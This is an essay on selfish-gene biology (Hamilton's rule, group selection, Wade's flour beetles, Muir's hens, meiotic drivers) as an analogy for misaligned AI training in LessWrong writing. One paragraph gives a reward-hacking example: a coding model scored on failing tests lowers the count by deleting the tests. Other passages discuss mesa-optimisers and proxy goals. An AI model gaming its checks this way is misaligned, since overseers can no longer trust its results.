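# Selfish genes as a model of misaligned optimisation in LessWrong writing

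## Genes, bodies and the comparison with AI training

In the gene-centred view of evolution, natural selection is a competition between genes, and bodies are the means by which they compete. Copies of an animal's genes can last for millions of years after it dies, and the genes that are common today are the ones whose effects on earlier bodies led to more copies. Biologists developed the view in the 1960s and 1970s as a theory about animals and plants. Since 2007, writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, have also applied it to AI. Natural selection built human brains by selecting for one thing, the copying of genes, yet people use contraception. The LessWrong writers ask whether training AI systems could end in a similar mismatch.

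### Replicators and vehicles

In the mid-twentieth century, biologists often explained a trait by its benefit to the species. The American biologist George Williams attacked such explanations in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Stearns (2011) writes in *George Christopher Williams* that Williams changed the field by insisting that selection acts much more effectively on genes and individuals than on groups or species.

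For this argument, Williams defined a gene as any hereditary information under selection pressure several times greater than its rate of mutation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). The ratio matters because selection can't build anything up if copying errors change the information faster than selection sorts the versions. His definition doesn't mention DNA, so in principle something made of other material could qualify.

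Richard Dawkins, a British zoologist, took the idea further in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). He called "anything in the universe of which copies are made" a replicator. He used the term vehicle for an entity that replicators produce and that helps them multiply by interacting with its environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* gives the example of deer, in which the individual deer are the vehicles and the genes that make some of them faster are the replicators.

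The deer is not a replicator, because it reproduces sexually. Each fawn gets a shuffled half of each parent's genome, so no deer's full set of genes survives into the next generation. A short stretch of DNA often passes intact through many generations. Dawkins named three properties of a replicator, which short stretches of DNA have and bodies lack: long life in the form of copies, fecundity and accurate copying. The more shuffling there is, the shorter the stretch that counts as a replicator. Dawkins allowed that in a species without sex, one can treat the entire genome as a single replicator.

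Philosophers of biology have disputed parts of this. Some hold that natural selection requires only reproduction, not high-fidelity copying. David Hull preferred "interactor" to "vehicle" because "vehicle" makes the body sound like a passive container, when its success or failure as a unit causes some genes to leave more copies than others. Dawkins wanted to give the body less emphasis, and later wrote that he had coined "vehicle" in order to bury it. The comparison with AI needs only the distinction between what gets copied and what acts in the world.

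### How an allele spreads

At a given place in the genome a population usually has several versions of a gene, called alleles. Since only one allele can occupy a given place on a given chromosome, one allele's gain in share is another's loss. Dawkins wrote that a gene's "alleles are its deadly rivals", while the other genes in the body are part of its environment, like the weather. A short rule covers what happens to an allele's share of the population from one generation to the next:

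p′ = p · w / w̄

Here p is the allele's current share of all the copies at that place, and p′ is its share one generation later. The allele's fitness, w, is the average number of copies that each existing copy leaves in the next generation, and w̄ is the same average over all the alleles together.

Suppose an allele has a share of 1%, and each of its copies leaves 1.01 copies where the rival allele leaves 1. The population average is then 0.01 × 1.01 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.0001, and the new share is 0.01 × 1.01 / 1.0001, or about 1.01%. Nobody watching the population would notice. But the gain compounds. With the same advantage in every generation the allele has a share of 2.7% after 100 generations, half after about 460, and 99% after about 920. (The rule as written ignores chance and new mutations. In a real population bad luck eliminates most rare alleles early, even helpful ones.)

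The rule depends only on the ratio of w to w̄. If both fitnesses were halved, to 0.505 and 0.5, the allele's share would rise exactly as before, but the population would halve every generation. A million animals would fall to fewer than 8,000 after seven generations. Natural selection therefore favours alleles that are copied more than their rivals, regardless of the population's size or health.

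Future effects don't enter the equation either, because every quantity on its right-hand side belongs to the present generation. An allele that gives a 1% advantage now but will kill its carriers in a drought 500 generations away spreads just as fast as a harmless allele with the same advantage. By the time the drought comes, it makes up more than half of the copies of the gene.

### Hamilton's rule and inclusive fitness

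An allele can also gain copies through bodies other than the one it sits in. The British biologist William Hamilton worked out the condition in 1964. An allele that makes its carrier help a relative at some cost to itself will spread if

rB > C

where B is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, C is the number the helper gives up, and r is the relatedness of the two. For a rare allele, r is close to the probability that the relative has inherited the same allele from a shared ancestor. Between full siblings the sum is easy. The helper got the allele from the mother with probability one half, and she passed it to the sibling with probability one half, which makes a quarter. The father's side adds another quarter, so r is one half.

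If a brother gives up one child of his own so that his sister can raise three more than she otherwise would, the allele behind his behaviour spreads, because half of three is 1.5, which exceeds 1. With two extra children, the gain only equals the loss. If she is his half-sister, r is a quarter, and three extra children are too few.

Hamilton's reasoning gives biologists a broader measure of success than counting an animal's young. This measure, inclusive genetic fitness, is an organism's effect on the copying of its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives weighted by relatedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* calls these two parts the personal component and the kin component. The British biologist John Maynard Smith gave the example of helping a sister to raise a child she would not otherwise have, which adds one half to the helper's inclusive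 fitness. The sister's other children do not count, because they do not result from the help.

Inclusive fitness is an awkward concept, and the awkwardness returns in the arguments about AI. The rule for allele frequency describes alleles, whereas inclusive fitness is a property of a whole organism. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Relatedness and altruism*, calls inclusive fitness theory a hybrid of gene-level and organism-level thinking, and notes that even Hamilton's simple rule has come under attack. Maynard Smith reports Dawkins's view that Hamilton would have done better to drop fitness and reason about genes throughout. The two ways of counting usually agree, but they disagree when an allele gains copies by damaging the body that carries it. In that case, the statement that evolution "optimises organisms for inclusive genetic fitness" is false as it stands.

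### What "selfish" means

The statement that a gene optimises for its own propagation is shorthand for a process of selection. Versions of the gene had different effects on bodies, and the versions whose effects led to more copies are now common. Those effects look as though someone had chosen them for that purpose, but nothing in the process represents a goal or compares ways of reaching one. Dawkins wrote in *Replicators and Vehicles* (1982) that biologists may speak of adaptations as being for the preservation of DNA, but that DNA "itself just is" and is not for anything.

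"Selfish" is a shorthand of the same sort. It refers to the competition between alleles for one place in the genome, not to the animal's temperament. The brother who gave up a child for his sister's three acted generously, and the allele behind his generosity is as selfish in Dawkins's sense as any other. One can check a sentence of this kind by restating it in terms of which alleles became more common and why. "The gene wants to get into the next generation" can be restated this way, but "Evolution wanted people to value children" cannot, at least not without a good deal of extra work, because it attributes to a process an intention about what people value.

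### The posts of November 2007

Between 2 and 19 November 2007, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published at least fourteen posts on evolution on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog to which he and the economist Robin Hanson contributed. The posts moved to LessWrong, which he founded, when it opened in 2009. Most of them later went into the collection *The Simple Math of Evolution*, along with a March 2007 post about foods and entertainments more intense than anything in the ancestral environment. The collection's stated aim is to show how far human aspirations have diverged from the evolutionary history behind them.

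In a passage from one of the posts, quoted on LessWrong's *Evolution* page, Yudkowsky explains that he spent so long on biology because natural selection is a practice case. It has a single criterion, relative reproductive success, yet people still predict its results badly. For example, they expect animals to limit their breeding for the good of the group. He argued that anyone who gets this simple case wrong has little hope with a more complicated optimiser. The use of evolution to argue about AI predates these posts. The same page lists a 2026 post in which Wei Dai, another long-standing contributor, returns to an evolutionary argument for AI misalignment that he wrote down in 2003.

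The series opens with Yudkowsky's *An Alien God* (2007), which argues that evolution has no helpful spirit behind it, only a correlation between what a gene does to bodies and how many copies of it appear in the next generation. Yudkowsky suspects that many people who no longer believe God designed the rabbit still imagine such a spirit, which he calls the Evolution Fairy. They ask which genes would be "helpful" without asking what those genes would help.

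He then uses the correlation to explain features of nature that are hard to reconcile with a benevolent designer. Foxes seem built to catch rabbits and rabbits to escape foxes, because fox genes compete with other fox genes, rabbit genes compete with other rabbit genes, and no single process oversees both. Old elephants starve once their last set of teeth has worn out. They will have no more young whether or not they die painlessly, so an allele for dying painlessly would gain no copies. In the rule for allele frequency, its w equals that of its rival, so its share stays the same. The human retina has its light-sensitive cells at the back, behind the nerves. An engineer would turn it round, but no single mutation can do that and leave the eye working.

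Yudkowsky ends *An Alien God* by comparing evolution to Azathoth, the blind idiot god in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. LessWrong's *Evolution as Alien God* page still describes a god of great power and great stupidity, interested only in the relative fitness of genes within a species. The comparison works well against the idea of evolution as a fairy. But even an idiot god has a mind, so the image can still lead readers to think of evolution as an agent with one fixed desire that its creatures failed to share, although the text of *An Alien God* rules out that reading.

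### The comparison with training

The 2007 posts came before the years in which AI companies built their main products by training large neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the network's error on some task, and repeats this a vast number of times. Engineers choose the measure of error. They do not write the resulting behaviour by hand, and this is the likeness that writers on AI safety seized on. The usual pairings are these:

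| In evolution | In AI training | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Whether keeping the better of several variants resembles calculating an improvement |
| Genome | The network's parameters, or the learning rules that engineers write | Which of the two is the right match |
| Drives such as hunger and lust | Goals the network learns | Whether trained networks have goals in the relevant sense |
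| Inclusive genetic fitness | The training objective | Whether fitness is a target at all |

The hardest part of the comparison is deciding what in AI training corresponds to the genome. A human genome builds a brain, but a person acquires their knowledge and most of their particular wants through decades of learning. On that view, the genome resembles the code that engineers write before training starts, and childhood resembles the training run. Steven Byrnes argued along these lines in a 2021 post against using evolution as an analogy for how people will build AI of human-level generality. If he is right, the gap between human desires and genetic fitness is rather weak evidence about the gap between a network's goals and its training objective.

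The comparison is also weak in treating fitness as an objective. An engineer writes down a training objective before the run begins, and the training program computes it at every step, whereas nobody wrote down inclusive fitness and no part of natural selection calculates it. Kaj Sotala argued in 2023 that genetic fitness is a measure of how strongly selection acts, not its target. Some writers defend the comparison between gradient descent and natural selection. In 2022, Oliver Sourbut set out conditions under which a form of gradient descent is mathematically equivalent to selection, though real training may or may not meet them.

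Writers on the subject also call the outer process (natural selection or gradient descent) the base optimiser. A mesa-optimiser is a product of that process that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. A person is a mesa-optimiser in this sense, but a taste bud is not.

### Three lessons to keep apart

People draw at least three lessons about AI from this biology, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

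One lesson is that selection produces whatever meets its criterion, which may not be what anyone hoped for. In the wild, the only person hoping for a result is the biologist predicting it. Yudkowsky describes amateur biologists who start from the design they would like, then look for a reason why it would raise fitness, and get the prediction wrong as a result. The lesson matters more when someone does the selecting, such as an experimenter, a breeder or a company that writes a scoring rule for its AI. The selector then has an intention, and one can check whether the result followed that intention or the criterion.

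Even if a selection process uses exactly the right criterion, its product may pursue something else that happened to go along with it. LessWrong's page on adaptation-executers, organisms that carry out behaviours that worked for their ancestors without aiming at fitness, describes evolution as a historical fact about which ancestors reproduced. An organism's genes are a result of what worked in the past, so its behaviour makes most sense when considered under past conditions. Not aiming at fitness need not cause any harm. A bacterium, for example, copies itself very well without wanting anything. Problems start when an animal or a machine is guided by a proxy, something measurable or felt that used to accompany the real objective, and its circumstances change so that the two no longer go together.

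The remaining lesson is that parts of a selected system can spread at the expense of the whole. The Encyclopedia of Life Sciences' *Selection* (2001) points out that meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, gives chromosomes an opportunity to raise their own rate of reproduction. Parts can do this only if they have a route into the next generation that does not depend entirely on the success of the whole. Genes in a sexual species have such a route, because each egg or sperm carries only half of the parent's genome and a gene can get into more than half of them. A neural network's parameters do not, because engineers copy the network as a complete file, much as an asexual organism passes on its entire genome, and no parameter can leave more copies than another. The lesson is therefore more likely to apply to populations of AI systems, or to text and code that pass from one system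 to another, than to a single network in training.

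## Flour beetles selected for small populations

The zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards and several other biologists believed that predators limit their own breeding to avoid running out of prey, an idea George Williams attacked in 1966. They reasoned that foxes breeding without limit would eat all their rabbits and starve, while a population that bred less would survive and send colonists into the empty territory. Biologists call this group selection, in which a trait becomes common because groups that have it die out less often or multiply faster. Yudkowsky revisited the dispute in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) because of a later experiment on beetles, which he took as a warning to anyone who expects natural selection to produce outcomes they would like.

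### Why restraint loses

A fox that limits its breeding gets no more of the rabbits it spares than any other fox does. In a hypothetical valley of ten foxes, each normally raises four cubs. One carries an allele for restraint and raises three. The spared rabbits feed five more cubs, spread evenly over the valley, or half a cub per fox on average. The restrained fox ends up with 3.5 cubs and each of the others with 4.5.

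The foxes in the valley have now raised 44 cubs instead of 40, so restraint has helped the group. But the restrained fox was 10% of the old generation, and its young are only 8% of the new one. The allele for restraint will keep becoming rarer as long as other foxes eat what its carriers spare.

Ordinary selection on individuals can favour small litters, so a small litter isn't evidence of restraint in this sense. Yudkowsky gives the example of a bird that lays four big eggs instead of eight small ones because more of its chicks survive. When readers objected that rabbits under stress reabsorb their fetuses, he replied that delaying reproduction to raise one's own lifetime output is different from giving it up for others. He added that Williams had shown that the known cases of apparent restraint fit the first description very closely.

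### When group selection can work

Restraint does better if restrained foxes mostly live near each other. Suppose two valleys each have ten foxes. Eight are restrained in the first valley and two in the second. As before, each restrained fox gives up one cub and makes room for five more in its own valley.

In the first valley, every fox gains four cubs from the spared rabbits, so the restrained foxes raise seven each and the others eight. In the second, every fox gains one, so the restrained foxes raise four each and the others five. The restrained foxes' share falls in both valleys, from 80% to 78% in the first and from 20% to 17% in the second. But the foxes in the first valley raise 72 cubs and those in the second only 48, so the allele's overall share rises from 50% to 53%, or 64 of the 120 cubs.

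The general condition, as Yudkowsky states it, is

C/B < F_ST

where C is what restraint costs the animal that shows it and B is what the animals around it gain. F_ST is the average relatedness between a randomly chosen animal and a randomly chosen neighbour, a neighbour being anyone who benefits from the restraint. This is Hamilton's rule rearranged, with the average neighbour in place of a particular relative. If foxes mix at random F_ST is zero, and no benefit is big enough. If every valley holds only one type, it is one.

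In the example, F_ST is the squared gap between a valley's share and the overall share, divided by the product of the overall share and one minus the overall share, which gives 0.3² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.36. This counts a fox among its own neighbours, since it gets its part of the spared rabbits. C/B is 1/5, or 0.2, which is below F_ST, so restraint spreads. If each restrained fox had made room for only two more cubs, C/B would have been 0.5, and the allele's overall share would have dropped to 48%.

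Real fox populations are unlikely to differ this much between valleys. At a lower F_ST of 0.05, each cub a fox gave up would have to make room for more than twenty others. Yudkowsky also cites a computer simulation in which altruists reduce their own fitness to benefit their whole group. With the settings in the first row of the table, altruists barely survive alongside selfish animals.

| Settings | Outcome |
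|---|---|
| Altruists lose 3% of their fitness; all-altruist groups do twice as well as all-selfish ones; groups of 25; migrants from other groups replace 20% of deaths | Both types persist |
| Same, with groups of 50 | Selfish animals take over |
| Same, with a cost of 6% | Selfish animals take over |
| Same, with half the benefit | Selfish animals take over, or nearly |
| Cost above 10% | Altruism needs groups of only about five |

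Group size matters because group selection acts only on differences between groups, and small groups differ more from one another by chance. A fox that raises three cubs instead of four has 25% fewer offspring, a reduction far outside the range in which altruists survived at a group size of 25.

So group selection for restraint is possible but takes unusual conditions. Yudkowsky thinks that observation settled the argument more than the mathematics did, since predators turned out not to hold back and their populations do crash. (He admits to forgetting which species the biologists were arguing about.)

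### Wade's experiment

Even if the right conditions for group selection are rare in nature, an experimenter can create them. Michael Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, did this with the red flour beetle, a pest of stored grain. He kept many separate populations and selected among them every 37 days by their number of adults, favouring those with the most in one treatment and those with the fewest in another. A control series had no selection between populations, so any change there had to come from competition among the beetles within each population.

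The selected populations responded within three or four generations and at times differed from the controls by more than 200%. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) report in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* that after nine rounds, populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20.

The controls fell from over 200 adults to about 50, although nobody was selecting them for small size. Selection among individuals caused the decline, which makes it a good laboratory example of an allele spreading regardless of its effect on the population. Cannibalism is one likely cause, since, as Goldsby and colleagues point out, it can give a beetle an advantage over the others in its group while making the group smaller. In the high treatment, selection between groups was strong enough to prevent most of this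 decline, assuming those populations started at about the same size as the controls.

### What the beetles actually did

Yudkowsky mentions only the treatment that favoured small populations. He writes that the adults "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae", rather than restraining their breeding and living in peace. This has become the standard version on LessWrong, but it's partly wrong.

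Wade measured nine traits that might explain the differences in numbers. On average, adults in the low populations ate eggs and larvae at a lower rate than the controls, and at about the same rate as adults in the high populations. The low populations were much smaller than the controls, which Wade called unexpected, since going by the averages they should have been at least as large.

He explained it by looking at the low populations one at a time. They differed significantly from each other in five of the nine traits. Some had more cannibalism than the controls, some took longer to develop, and some laid fewer eggs. He concluded that a population can become small in many ways, and that averaging over all the low populations had hidden this. Goldsby and colleagues' statement that cannibalism was higher where small groups were favoured fits some of the low populations but not their average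 in the 1976 paper.

The paper doesn't support the detail about female larvae, although it is the only one Yudkowsky cites for the experiment. Wade measured sex ratio, and it doesn't appear to have varied much between the low populations, whereas one would expect it to vary if adults in some of them had been picking out females. The claim might come from a later paper, such as the longer *An Experimental Study of Group Selection* (1977), which ProQuest lists among Wade's publications. Until someone finds the source, it's better to leave the detail out.

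The beetles were already cannibals before selection. *Effects of flour conditioning on cannibalism of T. castaneum eggs and pupae*, a laboratory study of the same species, describes cannibalism as a very important influence on the beetle's numbers. Over four days in that study, larvae ate twelve eggs, adult females ate seven, and adult males ate the fewest. A modest change in this existing behaviour could therefore shrink a population.

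### Selecting on a number

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that the group selectionists started from the result they wanted and never asked what else the same process would favour. Someone who asked which inherited differences would leave fewer adults in a jar of flour would fairly soon have considered that beetles might eat the young.

I think this point survives the corrections to the beetle story, and in one respect the real data illustrate it better. Wade selected populations by their number of adults, counted every 37 days. Eating eggs lowers that count, and so does slow development, because beetles that are still larvae on counting day aren't included. Someone hoping for beetles that showed restraint wouldn't have had slow developers in mind, but they meet the criterion just as well.

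Yudkowsky's stronger statement does not hold up. He writes that "of course" selecting for small populations would not select for beetles that restrained their own breeding, yet some of the low populations had lower fecundity than the controls. Whether laying fewer eggs counts as restraint is debatable, but it is close to the outcome he says the procedure could not produce. Wade wanted to know whether selection between populations could change their size, and he found that it could. It was biologists of the previous decade, not Wade, who had hoped to find restraint and were disappointed.

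The AI counterpart is a badly specified score. An engineer who wants a working program might score a coding model by the number of tests that fail. Fixing the program lowers that number, but so does deleting the tests, which AI researchers call reward hacking. As with the beetles, the process produces what the selector measured. Wade's low populations also suggest that repeated runs under the same scoring rule may satisfy it in different ways, so a good result in one run would be weak evidence about the next.

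Wade selected for small populations, and the populations shrank. Any mismatch was between that criterion and what an onlooker might have wanted. No beetle was trying to keep the population small or pursuing a different aim instead, so the case doesn't bear on whether AI systems will acquire goals of their own.

### Muir's hens and the return of group selection

Biologists have since revived group selection in a more careful mathematical form, usually called multilevel selection, which tracks selection both within and between groups. In the comments under *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, an economics professor who had edited a journal issue on the subject agreed that Williams had been right about Wynne-Edwards, but said that later work had laid out the conditions under which higher-level selection does operate. Yudkowsky replied that his post had already allowed for the revival. The passage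 that does so also grants that evolved ways of punishing cheats "change the game entirely".

A harder problem for the essay is that group selection has sometimes produced the result people hoped for. In 1982 the animal breeder William Muir began breeding White Leghorn hens to live in cages with many birds. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes how he housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a unit. Yearly mortality in these cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. The unselected control hens lived one to a cage, so changes in conditions from year to year could explain some of the fall, but the fall is very large.

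The biologist David Sloan Wilson, a long-standing defender of group selection, gives a more dramatic account in Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. He writes that Muir also bred a line from the most productive hen in each cage, and that these hens were bullies that had laid well by suppressing their neighbours. By Wilson's account, after six generations their descendants were killing each other and egg production had fallen, while in the line bred from the best cages it had risen by 160%.

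Muir's 1996 paper compares the selected hens with an unselected control, and a companion paper on the hens' behaviour (Craig and Muir, 1996) adds a commercial strain. Neither comparison is with a line bred from the best hen in each cage. That comparison would clearly illustrate a bad score beside a good one, but because these papers don't report it, I would put much less weight on that half of the story.

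Critics of Wilson reply that the caged hens were sisters, which makes this kin selection. He answers that the hens were sisters under both methods, so kinship can't explain why the results differed. That answer depends on the doubtful second line. The dispute seems smaller than either side implies under the formula, though. Hens with the same father have a relatedness of at least a quarter, so F_ST in these cages was high, and selection could favour peaceful hens even if being peaceful put each of them at a disadvantage. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions that help group selection most, all of which a breeder can arrange but foxes can't: small groups, close relatives, little migration and no survivors from failed groups.

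Computer programs can meet the conditions too. Goldsby and colleagues ran 400 groups of self-copying programs, which could run faster by performing one of five logic tasks. Some tasks increased speed more than others, so programs competing within a group did best by performing one of those. At intervals the groups competed, and the group performing the widest variety of tasks was copied. The average group performed 4.5 kinds of task when there was competition both within and between groups, compared with 0.8 when there was competition only within them. When 5% of new programs landed in another group, the 4.5 average fell to 3.0, and at 20% it fell to 2.1.

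In groups that contained several lineages, the programs that performed the most highly rewarded tasks also limited their copying, which let the others coexist with them. So group selection did eventually produce reproductive restraint, although the researchers had selected for variety.

The outcome of selection depends on which ways of scoring well are available, so the beetle story does not show that selection reliably produces something horrible. Muir selected for survival and egg production in the kind of cage where the hens would have to live, and a cage of birds that kill each other does badly on both. Selecting on a count of adult beetles leaves many more ways to score well. Deaths and eggs are easy to count, but much of what people want from an AI system, such as honesty, is hard to measure. Engineers therefore often have to score a proxy for the quality they want and then work out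 what else would raise the score.

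## Genes that spread by harming their carriers

Competition between individual beetles shrank the population in Wade's unselected control jars, and competition between the genes inside a single animal can also shrink a population. An animal has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and each copy normally has an equal chance of being passed to any given offspring. Under that rule, a gene spreads only if it helps its carriers or their relatives leave more offspring. A driving gene is passed to more than half of its carriers' offspring, so it can spread even if those carriers have fewer offspring. Yudkowsky used such genes in *Evolving to Extinction* (2007) to argue that natural selection can make a species extinct.

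### Why males are as common as females

Yudkowsky starts with the sex ratio. One male can father the young of many females, so a species with few males ought to grow faster than one with equal numbers of males and females. He imagines two groups on either side of a mountain. Mothers in group A have two sons and two daughters each, and mothers in group B have one son and three daughters. If each group starts with 100 mothers, both have 400 children in the first generation. Group A's 200 daughters then have 800 children and group B's 300 daughters have 1,200, which is 50% more. A generation later the totals are 1,600 and 3,600, so group B has 125% more.

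Suppose a mother who has only sons appears in group B. The group has three females for every male, so a son fathers twelve children on average while a daughter bears four. An ordinary mother has 24 grandchildren, twelve through her son and twelve through her three daughters. The mother of four sons has 48. An allele that causes all-male families therefore spreads in group B, and males become more common until the advantage is gone. In group A, every mother has 16 grandchildren whatever her mix of sons and daughters.

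In *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, William Hamilton (1967) credits the argument to the geneticist Ronald Fisher and states it more exactly. The sex ratio settles where parents as a whole spend equal effort on sons and daughters, so if sons took half as much effort to raise as daughters, there would be two sons for every daughter. The number of mates a successful male has does not affect the ratio.

Fisher's argument does assume that males compete for mates across the whole population. If brothers compete mainly with each other, extra sons bring their mother very little. Hamilton considered n females who lay their eggs in one place and whose young mate only with each other before the daughters leave. The best share of sons for a mother is then

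(n − 1) / 2n

which is a quarter for two mothers and close to a half for many. For one mother alone it is zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise her daughters. Bark beetles fit this well. Hamilton cites a count of 21 males among 196 beetles in a species that mates before leaving the nest, and 26 males among 58 in a species that probably mates afterwards.

### A driver on the Y chromosome

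Fisher's argument measures an allele's success by how many grandchildren its carrier has, which is the wrong measure for a gene on the Y chromosome. Female mammals have two X chromosomes, and males have an X and a Y. Half of a male's sperm carry his X and produce daughters, and the other half carry his Y and produce sons, so a gene on the Y gains copies only through sons.

Suppose a mutation on the Y chromosome lets the sperm that carry it fertilise every egg. A male with this driver fathers only sons, and all of them inherit it. If he finds mates as easily as other males do, he has as many children as they do but twice as many sons. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers among males therefore doubles each generation. If 1% of males carry the driver at first, the ratio is 1 to 99. After ten generations it is 1,024 to 99, so about 91% of males are carriers. Only the other 9% have daughters,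 who make up half of their children, so the next generation is about 4% female.

The table shows what happens to a population that starts with 1,000 females, each of whom has two children.

| Generation | Males carrying the driver | Females alive | Female share of the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,000 | 49.5% |
| 5 | 24% | 743 | 38% |
| 7 | 56% | 341 | 22% |
| 10 | 91% | 7 | 4% |

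By the tenth generation there are about 76 males for seven females, and the average male has 0.18 children. An ordinary Y chromosome then leaves 0.09 copies of itself and a driving one leaves 0.18. Both numbers are falling toward zero, but the driving Y still leaves twice as many copies, so its share of Y chromosomes keeps growing.

Hamilton ran the same model from one carrier in 1,000 males. By the fifteenth generation the expected number of females was below one.

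A driver on the X chromosome spreads about a third as fast, because an X chromosome spends only about a third of its generations in males, where this driver has its effect. Males who carry it father only daughters, so the population at first grows faster, as in Yudkowsky's group B. If a male can fertilise at most two females, as Hamilton assumed, some females go without a mate from generation 27, and the population later dies out.

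There is some evidence of such collapses. *A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae* cites laboratory colonies of fruit flies that collapsed under natural sex-chromosome drivers, and a wild population of the fly *Drosophila neotestacea* in Washington State that crashed after a driver on the X left it without males. These were populations rather than whole species, but a species that had died out this way would no longer be around to study. Hamilton thought that a freely mixing species with a Y chromosome prone to such mutations could not last long.

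### Yudkowsky's mice

Yudkowsky presents the Y driver as a real gene in mice, a distorter on the male sex chromosome that "causes only male children to be born". He suggests that group selection may keep it rare. He adds that if mice could fly and migrated for the winter, they would probably form a single breeding population and the gene would drive them extinct.

The well-known driver in mice is the t haplotype, a long block of genes inherited together. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) places it on chromosome 17, a non-sex chromosome that males and females both carry in pairs. It therefore spreads through daughters as well as sons and does not make a population run out of females.

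Yudkowsky may have combined the t haplotype with Hamilton's hypothetical Y. His remark about group selection fits the t haplotype, because the geneticist Richard Lewontin proposed a similar explanation for its rarity. *Impact of Migration and Fitness on the Stability of Lethal T-Haplotype Polymorphism* (Durand, Ardlie and colleagues, 1997) describes Lewontin's proposal as a balance between chance changes in small groups of mice and migration between the groups. The prediction about flying mice doesn't fit, because in most variants of the haplotype, embryos with two copies die, so it could not take over completely even in one enormous population.

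Some mosquitoes carry drivers that produce mostly sons. In *Aedes aegypti*, which spreads yellow fever and dengue, the driver sits close to the gene that makes an embryo male. As sperm form, it breaks the matching chromosome, which would have produced a daughter. Shin, Behura and Severson (2019), in *Genome-Wide Transcriptome Profiling Reveals Genes Associated with Meiotic Drive System*, report an average of 85% sons when males of a strongly driving strain mated with susceptible females. At that strength, the odds that a male carries the driver rise by a factor of 1.7 per generation, compared with 2 for a driver that produces only sons. The population would still be 15% female if every male carried the driver, and it might survive because mosquitoes lay many eggs.

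Hamilton suggested that releasing a few males carrying such a driver could in theory wipe out a pest. Researchers are now trying to build artificial drivers to control mosquitoes.

Yudkowsky describes a real mechanism, in which an allele can gain copies through an effect on sperm that doesn't benefit the animal producing them. But his example is wrong about the animal, and his arithmetic describes a perfect driver with nothing opposing it.

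### What keeps the t haplotype rare

A male mouse with one copy of the t haplotype, a block of genes, makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it. Genes in the block produce substances that impair the tails of his sperm, but another gene in the block partly protects the sperm that carry it, so the unprotected sperm swim badly. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that, in laboratory crosses, fathers with one copy passed it to 90% of their young by females without it. Mothers passed it to 52%, about what fair inheritance would give.

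When two carriers mate, about half of the mother's eggs and roughly four fifths of the father's successful sperm contain the driver, so around 40% of the embryos get two copies and die. If nothing else held the driver back, it would spread until about two thirds of newborn mice carried one copy. The copies lost in dead embryos would then balance the copies gained by drive.

Manser, König and Lindholm (2020), in *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, found far fewer carriers. Over four and a half years, 11.8% of 3,126 newborns in a wild population were carriers, and the share was falling. They attribute this to female mice often mating with several males. At least 47% of the 682 litters had more than one father, and they estimated the true rate of multiple mating at 61% after allowing for matings that left no young. In earlier laboratory trials, a carrier competing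 with a normal male fathered only 11% of the litter. The driver had disabled half of his sperm, and the rest seemed to perform poorly too.

Manser and colleagues calculated that the t haplotype should disappear wherever more than 58% of litters come from multiple matings. The estimate of 61% for this population is just above that threshold, but the threshold's margin of error runs from 52% to 74%, so the model doesn't establish that the gene will disappear there. The model does explain why the gene's frequency is so far below two thirds. When each female mated with only one male, carriers fathered about as many young as other males, so the low frequency depends on competition between males' sperm.

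A driver can also change how its carriers behave. Runge and Lindholm (2021), in *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system*, found that mice with the t haplotype were more likely to leave home than other mice. One possible explanation is that leaving a crowded population could take a carrier to a place where females have fewer mates. But the experiments did not find that carriers left more readily when crowding was worse, so this explanation remains uncertain.

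Drivers in other species have similar effects on inheritance. The figures below for mice, maize and *Drosophila simulans* come from Presgraves and colleagues. Those for *Drosophila pseudoobscura* come from *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019), and those for the mosquito come from *Heritable strategies for controlling insect vectors of disease*.

| Driver | Where it sits | Effect on inheritance | How common it is | What holds it back |
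|---|---|---|---|---|
| t haplotype, house mouse | Chromosome 17 | 90–100% of a male carrier's young inherit it | 0–30% of mice in a population | Death or sterility with two copies |
| *Ab10*, maize | Chromosome 10 | 70–83% of young inherit it through the egg | About 6% of maize lines | Fewer seeds and weaker pollen with two copies |
| *Dox*, fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* | X chromosome | Over 80% daughters | Drive is rarely visible | A suppressor gene |
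| SR, fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* | X chromosome | No fertile sons | Up to about 30% | Unclear |
| *Aedes aegypti* driver | Near the male-determining gene | 80–90% sons with susceptible females | Present in some populations | Resistance |

The list is probably not representative of drivers in general. Presgraves and colleagues point out that biologists first noticed the ones with obvious effects, such as skewed sex ratios. A weak driver, or one that has already replaced every rival, has little visible effect.

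### Transposons and cancer

Transposons are stretches of DNA that insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. An animal with more copies passes more of them on, so transposons can spread without biasing how chromosomes are divided between sperm. Yudkowsky's example is the P element, which appeared in fruit flies in the mid-twentieth century and reached every population of the species within about fifty years. Transposons cause mutations, most of them harmful. Presgraves and colleagues write that they nonetheless make up the largest single part of many animal and plant genomes, and that most are parasitic, though some have since acquired essential functions.

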